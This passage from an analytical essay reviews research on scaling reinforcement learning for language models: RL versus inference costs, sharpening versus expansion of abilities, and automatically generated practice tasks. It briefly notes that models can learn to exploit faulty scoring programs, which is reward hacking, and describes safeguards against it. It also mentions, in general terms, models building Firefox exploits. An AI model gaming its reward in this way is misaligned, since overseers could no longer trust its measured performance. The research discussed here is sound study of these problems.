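Because the slope for RL is half the slope for inference, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. To match an increase in inference by some factor, a developer has to increase RL by the square of that factor. Matching 3 times as much inference takes about 10 times as much RL, and matching 100 times as much takes about 10,000 times.

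Ord checks the estimate against later models. A chart from the launch of OpenAI's o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL. At equal scores, o3 also used about a third as many tokens as o1, as Ord's rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL training. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on tests of software engineering and science. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord doesn't know how much RL the model received, and he infers a tenfold increase partly because it would fit the pattern.

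The 10,000 figure is approximate. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in RL is 16.5 points for each, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL. The o3 chart gives about 7,400. A small error in reading the slope causes a large error in the multiple, but on all of these estimates, RL has to grow far more than inference for the same gain.

One possible reason is that attempts get longer as training proceeds, as they did for R1-Zero. If their length grew in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing would grow with the square of that number. A hundred times as much computing would then allow only ten times as many steps, halving the slope compared with training on attempts of fixed length. Developers might recover some of the loss by controlling attempt length.

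### What happens when RL budgets stop being small

Poor returns didn't matter much at first because RL was a tiny part of the cost of building a model. DeepSeek's RL for R1 used about 5% as much processor time as the pretraining underneath it. A tenfold increase from a small base is cheap, but the price climbs quickly as RL catches up with pretraining:

| RL computing as a share of pretraining, before the increase | Effect of ten times more RL on total training computing |
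|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 5% | 1.4 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL had already reached the size of its pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point. He estimated that developers had by then increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

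Ord also compares this with the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one of them from experiments with board games, suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference. By Ord's rule, it would take about a million times more RL. He calculates that for a model like Grok 4, this would mean replacing every processor in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected RL to provide "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and further gains to need far more compute.

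RL itself needs no customers, but if Ord is right, further progress would depend increasingly on expensive reasoning at the time of use. A laboratory can pay for that reasoning on a few important problems of its own, but would need paying customers to offer the same ability widely.

### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument, including that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it adds that RL lets models do some tasks they could not have done with any amount of thinking, including many of the long software tasks METR uses. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference therefore does not apply to those tasks. The reply concedes that these tasks tend to need long answers, so the developer still has to pay for the inference.

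Epoch AI objects to the 10,000 figure mainly because it relies on a few points from charts whose axes originally had no numbers. It also argues that the slope depends on the training method. In one academic comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its RL curve, scaling up RL would improve performance as much as scaling up inference by the same factor, and the required increase in RL would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. Epoch AI thinks efficiency has probably improved since, largely through better and more varied tasks, but it has no direct evidence from the laboratories.

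According to the reply, the inference cost may also be short-lived. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If it fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

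These savings lower the cost of existing abilities more than the cost of new ones. A developer at the frontier still pays full price for the newest abilities, and Ord's argument is about whether that frontier can keep moving. Epoch AI notes that cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones tend to be more brittle, so benchmark scores may exaggerate how much cheaper real work has become.

### Whether progress slowed in 2026

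In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online exchange with readers in February, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. Overall, he expected the contribution of extra computing to AI progress to fall by about half.

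Growth in the ECI has not slowed so far. The best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year and close to the earlier rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, up from the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning trend that Epoch AI fitted before either model came out predicts about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range.

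However, scores from different months are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI changed its scoring method in the autumn, which moved the scores of strong models by about a point on average. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September and 169 in November. An adjustment of that size would leave Fable 5.2 above the trend line but well inside the range. Bogaart and her colleagues also caution that it is "just one data point".

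The breakdown by field is only loosely consistent with Epoch AI's warning about checkable work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a September score of 170 in mathematics, a record, and 166 overall. In software engineering Astra scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Both fields are largely checkable, so the gap between them probably reflects the developers' priorities and methods as much as how easily a program can mark the work. Work without a clear check is harder to score this way. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

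The 2026 results count against an early slowdown, but they don't refute Ord. He forecast appreciable slowing from 2027 and expected some cheap RL growth to remain in 2026. He also pointed out that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost can keep rising while developers spend ever more on each answer. There is some sign of this at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 leads another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, only at its most expensive setting, and ties with its rivals one setting down. OpenAI's own charts, however, show its latest models matching the scores of Anthropic's at a much lower price. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI selected those charts, but if they are even roughly right, high scores don't require ever-higher prices.

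From here, growth in computing power will limit RL more tightly, because a laboratory that already spends as much computing power on RL as on pretraining can no longer scale RL up by shifting a small share of its budget. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a laboratory's RL computing grew at that rate, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years, and by Ord's rule it would be worth about as much as tripling the length of the model's answers. Faster progress would have to come from better methods, better tasks or something other than RL computing.

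### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Laboratories have also shown abilities that customers could not yet use. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had neither released nor named. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model in an internal evaluation, published the results it judged significant, and grouped them into 372 families of related results. The average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's expensive public service.

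The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a problem about infinite-dimensional algebras that dates from the 1940s. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the release solved "hundreds" of open questions, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

About 42% of the main results in this work come with machine-checked proofs in Lean, which are a very strong check. The rest depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Even a correct Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

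Mathematicians disagreed about the value of the collection. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era for mathematics. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't calculate a success rate. If each family of results answered one problem, the model would have produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems, but a family may cover several.

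The manuscripts are clear evidence of growth before release, since Infobae still described the model as unreleased at the end of November.

The model could plausibly have improved without feedback from users, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. No customer had to approve the answers, and a proof checker could in principle supply the reward during training as well as check the finished work. The public evidence shows how people and programs judged the results, but not which rewards OpenAI used to train the model. The problems were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this.

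Like other models pretrained on recent web text, this one is almost certainly not independent of earlier releases, which is the most demanding sense of growth without deployment. OpenAI has also had years of experience with its released products. In September it published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and Infobae attributes the solution to the same model. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. If the allegation were true, the result would depend partly on the current work of outsiders, though not necessarily on the release of any model.

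### Cyber abilities behind restricted access

Hacking is also easy to check, since an attack either gets into the target or doesn't. In November 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

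Restricted access is still small-scale deployment, because approved customers use the model outside the laboratory. The 81 flaws are evidence of growth before release only if OpenAI found them before it admitted those customers. The ability to find them could have come from training without user feedback, since a program can confirm that an attack works. But OpenAI had already released another GPT-6 model, so the ability probably depended in part on earlier releases. Access rules limit who can use an ability and don't show much about how the developer produced it.

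The head start that restriction provides may also be short. Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM 5.3, a Z.ai model whose parameters anyone can download, on a related but easier task: working backwards from a published security fix to the flaw it repairs. Attackers can use such flaws against people who haven't yet installed the fix. Bogaart and her colleagues describe how GLM 5.3, in an offline copy of this setting, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help. It failed to do the same to Google's Chrome. Firefox's developers already knew about these flaws, so the experiment doesn't show that GLM 5.3 could match GPT-6 Cyber at finding new ones.

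The Firefox experiments also depended on the outside world in a different way. Both tasks required a real browser, with real bugs, that people had built and maintained over many years, though neither required users of an AI model to supply a score.

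## Does the training create new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

In most published experiments, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Some experiments also show expansion, where a model learns to solve problems it could not solve before, but the largest such gain relied on worked solutions from another model. The difference matters to forecasts because sharpening cannot improve a model further once it reliably does everything it could occasionally do.

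### Measuring what a model can solve

A score based on one attempt per problem combines how many problems a model can solve at all with how reliably it solves them. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The chance of solving a problem at least once is again $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that problem, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all problems.

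Suppose a base model solves each of ten test problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once. But the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts per problem, because training left the model unable to solve four problems that it could sometimes solve before.

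In practice, researchers generate a fixed number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of them include at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, pass@128 for that problem is about 75%. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%.

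### The evidence for sharpening

Yue and colleagues argued for sharpening in April 2025 by comparing trained models with the base models they started from. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to the AIME, and made similar comparisons on coding and on mathematics with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate with 128 attempts per problem was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

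The team also listed which problems each version could solve. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a run of about 50 coding problems, another trained model failed four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

Coverage shrank as training went on. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics and tested it on 821 problems it had not practised:

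| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came after them.

Yue and colleagues attribute this to limited exploration. A program can explore the moves of Go from scratch, but the number of possible texts is vastly larger, so a language model explores only what pretraining has made plausible. Attempts that stray far from that are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Training therefore raises the probability of solutions the base model might have written anyway.

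The study tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that ended with a single answer, so the models never acted, saw a result and tried again. The researchers leave open whether models trained at larger scale would eventually overtake the base model, and suggest that acting in an environment and responding to the results might produce new abilities. Results also varied across the six training algorithms compared, and a few produced models that matched or slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts.

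### Did the base models only guess?

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, because a model may reach a right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They had a small DeepSeek model judge each solution's reasoning several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Under ordinary pass@k, a 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, as in Yue's study. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.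 Its lead was small on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

Their theory formalises why averaging over many rollouts favours sound reasoning, even though the verifier checks only the answer. Suppose one rollout in five uses sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. Under the GRPO formula, sound rollouts then get an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. But training can also reinforce a model's habit of reaching right answers for wrong reasons.

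The stricter measure weakens, but does not overturn, the case that training only sharpens existing abilities on hard competition problems. Yue and colleagues had also worried about guessing, so they read the solutions to the AIME problems that their 7-billion-parameter models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. They found sound reasoning on five of six such problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The sample is tiny, but they saw the same overall pattern in coding, where a guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

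### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues describe a 2025 study of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), whose researchers suspected that earlier work had trained in a single field for too few steps to allow real exploration. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL produced new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. Cai and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve.

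Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to create new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

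Their explanation is that most of the practice went to the wrong problems. If a model solves a problem on even 2% of attempts, its pass@256 is already above 99%, so more practice can hardly raise it. The practice still makes the model favour the solutions it finds most often, so it may lose others. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model began solving a fair number of them but stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model with a 0.3% success rate solves a problem within 256 attempts only about half the time.

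Training only on problems where all eight rollouts failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, because when every rollout in a group fails, each has an advantage of zero. This method instead gives each failed rollout a reward of −1 without comparing it with the others, which makes the failed approaches less probable and different ones more probable.

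A refined version, which weights each problem by how much it could still add to coverage, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training can expand a model's abilities without outside help, but the gain is three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the method stayed within half a point of the base model, and the researchers say nobody has verified the effect at larger scales.

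### Help from another model

The largest gains come from the curriculum method of Cai and colleagues, which sorts problems by difficulty for each model and trains near the limit of what it can solve. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models and 10.3 points higher than with ordinary training. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of the 538 cases that the base models had failed in 256 attempts. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed about 38 cases that the base models had solved.

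Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by only half a point on average in this study, but the effect varied widely between models. A Llama model lost 18 points on a standard set of competition problems, while Qwen3-8B gained 24 on the 2025 AIME, where it scored slightly higher than with the curriculum. This variation is a reason for caution about any general rule, including the claim that base models always outperform trained ones given enough attempts.

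The curriculum gains aren't evidence that a model can improve by itself, because the team fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model before each of the three rounds of RL. So few examples can't have covered much mathematics, but they could have taught a way of working, since the team asked the teacher to check its reasoning midway and to consider an alternative method. The team reports no run with the teacher's solutions alone, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from RL. Yue and colleagues found that imitation can expand coverage without further RL. A small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

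A laboratory can rely on a teacher without relying on users, because it could use its own unreleased model to write the solutions. But the laboratory with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy, so it would have to pay experts or find the solutions through a search that takes more compute.

### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a trained model's answers produce the gain from RL. Their main experiment used a model of 4 billion parameters and 120 AIME problems. RL raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts per problem the base model reached 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

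The team then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. The two models differed at only about 4% of tokens, but the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10% to about 4.5%, which suggests that pausing to check helps only at the right moment.

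The hybrid also reached 67.5% at 256 attempts, clearly above the trained model. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% range for the difference runs from slightly below zero to almost 11 points. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the extra compute the hybrid uses by running both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove that RL created new lines of reasoning. It suggests that the loss of coverage is partly a side effect of current methods, and that a better method might keep the reliability without losing coverage.

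### Where expansion appears

Some of the disagreement probably comes from testing different kinds of task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues found no expansion on standard tests of mathematics and coding, subjects that pretraining covers well.

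*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also suggests that the effect of RL depends on how the model was trained beforehand. When researchers applied RL directly to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school mathematics. When they first fine-tuned the same checkpoint on example solutions, RL raised only pass@1.

None of these studies tested a model above 32 billion parameters, or a task in which the model takes many actions and sees their results. Wen and colleagues attribute the size limit in most published work to the cost of training. The leading American laboratories also keep their base models private, so outsiders can't run the comparison on them. DeepSeek has published both R1-Zero and its base model, so a well-funded group could run it on those. Until someone does, any claim about whether these results hold for the strongest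 models is a guess.

### Reliability on long tasks

Even training that only makes existing abilities more reliable can let a model do tasks it could not do in practice before. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and only the final result can be checked. A base model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time.

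| | One step | The 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 60% | 0.004% |
| Trained model, 1 attempt | 95% | 36% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 0.9% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Training seems to have added nothing when measured on a single step, where both models have the same pass@256, but it looks like a large expansion of ability when measured on the whole task. The studies above used short problems, so they could miss much of what RL adds to longer work.

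Whether reliability counts as a new ability depends on what a program can check along the way. If it could check every step, the base model could retry each one up to five times and finish the task 81% of the time, using more compute. Reliability then mostly saves money. It becomes a new ability when errors stay hidden until the end. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and ignores any skills the model loses in training. If one of the 20 steps needs a lost skill, the trained model never finishes.

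### What this implies for growth inside a laboratory

If RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining limits what a model can do and RL brings it closer to that limit. Gains would come quickly and then level off until the laboratory improved the base model or found someone to supply new solutions. There may be much to gain before they level off. Across the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the share of problems a trained model solved on its first attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. On long tasks, closing even part of this gap could make a great practical difference without any users.

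The sharpening view supports the normal-technology position only where the ceiling is low because the knowledge isn't in the pretraining text, as with skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down. More RL of the same kind wouldn't teach those skills. But where the ceiling is low because pretraining was weak in a well-documented subject, a laboratory can raise it on its own.

If RL can also expand what a model can solve, a laboratory could repeat the cycle, with each round enabling the model to solve new problems. Forecasts based on the AlphaZero precedent depend on this kind of repeated gain, because AlphaZero improved far beyond its starting point through practice. The published evidence for it is modest, since the gains without a teacher are small and no study reviewed here shows them continuing over many rounds. The laboratory would also need a constant supply of new problems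 at the edge of the model's ability.

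## Can practice tasks be made without users?

Developers can now make large numbers of practice tasks without users, at least for work done entirely on a computer. Language models write the instructions, build simulated software and write the programs that mark the results, often for a few dollars or less per task. But many of these tasks are broken at first, and another program or a person has to repair them. It is also hard to confirm that a task is sound when the model that made it cannot solve it, and the laboratory with the strongest model needs tasks of that kind.

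### Where tasks come from

Existing problem sets are the easiest source of practice tasks, because an exam question with a known answer needs only a short marking program. But the supply is limited. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, point out that fixed sets of tasks become too easy as models improve and may leak into pretraining text. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, add that relying on known answers limits the kinds of problem a model can practise.

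Code repositories supply tasks in bulk because programmers have already written the tests. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) describes how other researchers make more of these tasks. SWE-smith rewrites parts of real programs to introduce bugs, and R2E-Gym works backwards from programmers' past changes. In experiments with SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, a similar collection, each doubling of the number of tasks raised performance by roughly the same amount, and this had not levelled off at tens of thousands of tasks. But the method covers only software, and few other occupations keep records that come with an automatic check.

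Hired experts can write tasks for almost any occupation, but slowly. Wang and colleagues estimate that making one task by hand for an agent that operates a computer takes hours of expert effort. If each task took three hours at $100 an hour, a set as large as theirs (32,112 tasks) would cost about $9.6 million.

Language models can also generate the tasks, which is how Wang and colleagues made theirs. The four sources compare roughly as follows:

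| Source | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing problem sets | A marking program | Finite supply, known answers, leaks into pretraining text |
| Code repositories with tests | Computing to set up and run each repository | Software work only |
| Hired experts | Hours of skilled work per task | Price and the number of available experts |
| Generation by models | Cents to a few dollars per task, plus checking | Broken tasks, and doubt about tasks the maker cannot solve |

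### How CUA-Gym builds a task

CUA-Gym generates practice tasks for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate software with a mouse and keyboard. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a scoring program, and all three have to agree. For example, the instruction might be to shade every cell in a revenue column below the column's average. The starting state would be a spreadsheet with that column unshaded, and the scoring program would have to open the finished file, calculate the average and check which cells have the right colour.

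Wang and colleagues divide the work between two AI agents, a generator and a discriminator. The generator writes one script that creates the starting state and another that produces the finished state, and runs them on two separate virtual machines (simulated computers). The discriminator writes the scoring program. It can read the instruction and inspect the state of both machines, but it cannot open the generator's scripts or working files. If one agent did both jobs, its scoring program would tend to repeat the steps that built the finished state instead of checking what the instruction asked for.

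A third agent, the orchestrator, accepts the task only if both scripts run without errors, the finished state scores 1 and the starting state scores 0. An automatic scan must also find no forbidden shortcuts in the scoring program, such as awarding points just because a file exists. If any condition fails, the discriminator sends feedback and the generator revises its scripts, for up to five rounds. The team found that tasks still failing after that mostly had ambiguous or impossible instructions, which rewriting the scripts could not fix.

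These conditions test the scoring program at only two points, so it could still misjudge a half-finished attempt or a valid solution that looks different from the generator's. The team therefore filters the accepted tasks again. Several language models vote on whether each task is clear, feasible and hard to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the task. The scoring program scores each attempt, and a separate model judges the final screenshot. If the two verdicts differ too much, the task goes back for repair. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts removed another 1,278, together about 12% of the tasks that had passed the earlier checks.

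Wang and colleagues created 32,112 tasks in 110 environments: 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications. Real websites are poorly suited to training because they require logins, limit how often a program can visit and cannot be reset to an earlier state on request. For each imitation, one agent planned the application, another wrote it and a third tested every button and form for faults. A program can then load different data into the same application, so an imitation mail service can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.

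### What the training achieved

The team used the GSPO method to train two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on 10,858 of these tasks. It tested them on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, and on WebArena, whose websites were not among the 94 imitations.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
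| 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The gains on OSWorld-Verified were substantial, and the smaller model matched the untrained larger one. The gains on WebArena were much smaller, which suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to the kinds of software they had practised on. Wang and colleagues ran their largest training runs only once because of the cost, so a gain of two points could also be partly due to chance.

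The researchers trained the smaller model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and the largest set produced the best scores, with no sign of levelling off. They also argue that a wider variety of environments brings gains that more practice in the same few cannot, but their evidence for this is weaker. It comes from an imitation learning experiment that compared 3,000 examples from 10 environments with 3,000 and then 6,000 examples from 80. Adding variety gave a modest improvement, and doubling the examples gave a larger one. The experiment didn't include 6,000 examples from 10 environments, so it can't show whether more examples would have made up for less variety.

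No user supplied a score at any stage, so CUA-Gym is a clear case of growth without a user signal. But it depended on earlier model releases. Wang and colleagues chose which applications to imitate based partly on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and partly on the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's models. They also warmed up their models on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a released model that had also helped screen the tasks.

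The warm-up alone can't explain the gains, because the smaller model scored only about 53% after it, slightly less than before. But the larger model did not surpass its teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It finished at 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, against the teacher's 72.9%, and at 56.0% on WebArena, against 65.6%. CUA-Gym therefore shows that generated tasks can help a model catch up with a stronger one, but not that they can improve the strongest model.

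### How many generated tasks are broken

About half of generated tasks can be useless if they aren't checked. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare. An agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. The average site had 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 made some task impossible. Typical defects were a checkout link that led nowhere, a price field that read "TBD", a product that cost $49 on one page and $59 on another, and a purchase button that did not respond.

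Such faults are easy to miss because each page looks plausible on its own. Simple rules, such as testing whether every link has a destination, raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2%. One pass by a language model looking for all kinds of defect raised it to 70.4%. The full method uses several specialised checkers, one of which searches for a sequence of actions that completes each task. It repairs a fault before the faults that depend on it, then checks the affected pages again. This raised the share to 94.8% and took an average of 18 minutes per site. The improvement also appeared when people tried the tasks, as they succeeded on 91.4% of them, up from 36.9%.

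A broken task mostly wastes computing power. Every attempt at it fails, so GRPO gives each attempt zero advantage and learns nothing from them. If half the tasks in a training set are broken, about half the attempts are wasted. Other methods may do worse, because they can learn from the failures to avoid correct behaviour. In the web study, removing the search for feasible action sequences cut the trained agent's success rate from 58.7% to 38.5%.

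A faulty scoring program is potentially worse, because a model can learn to exploit it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent build working copies of 149 real websites and write 7,400 tasks for them. Four graduate students checked a small sample and judged 90% of the tasks feasible, but the automatic marking correct for only 76%. The most common cause of marking errors was that resetting a site sometimes filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Running the validation program again fixed these errors.

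### Telling a hard task from a broken one

When every attempt at a generated task fails, the task may be broken or just difficult. The simplest way to decide is to have a strong model try to solve it. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated tasks, such as analysing logs or reorganising files, for agents that type commands into a terminal. They kept a task only if OpenAI's o3 solved it at least once in 16 attempts. About half of the candidates failed this test, which left 3,255 tasks.

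Training on these tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on similar generated tasks from 10.7% to 53.3%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of tasks written by people, rose only from 2.2% to 3.4%. The best of the study's three models improved from 1.1% to 6.7% on that benchmark, or from about one of the 89 tasks to about six.

This kind of filter discards valid tasks that are too hard for the solver, which are the tasks the solver itself could learn the most from. This matters little when a small model is learning from tasks that o3 can solve, but a lab trying to improve the strongest existing model would lose the problems it needs.

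One partial way around this is to have a model read the failed attempts and diagnose them. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for terminal tasks that no attempt had solved. They kept the tasks that seemed merely hard and discarded 94, about 2%, as flawed, usually because a test checked for something missing from the instruction. This keeps the hard tasks but relies on a model's judgement about problems that no model solved.

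Another way is to set the answer before writing the question. Noronha and colleagues, at Amazon, start from a blueprint that states which facts the solution needs, then build the data and the question. In their example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific suppliers are meeting the standard this quarter. They are not, because 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time and the requirement is 90%. To work this out, an agent has to identify the right records, ignore an 85% threshold that belongs to a different measure, and read past the first page of results. The system calculates the answer from the data it created, so no agent has to solve the task before it is added to the training set.

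This makes it possible to set problems that the setter could not solve. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is much harder. Tasks can also be hard in ways that don't depend on hiding an answer, and much difficult work has no answer that could be hidden.

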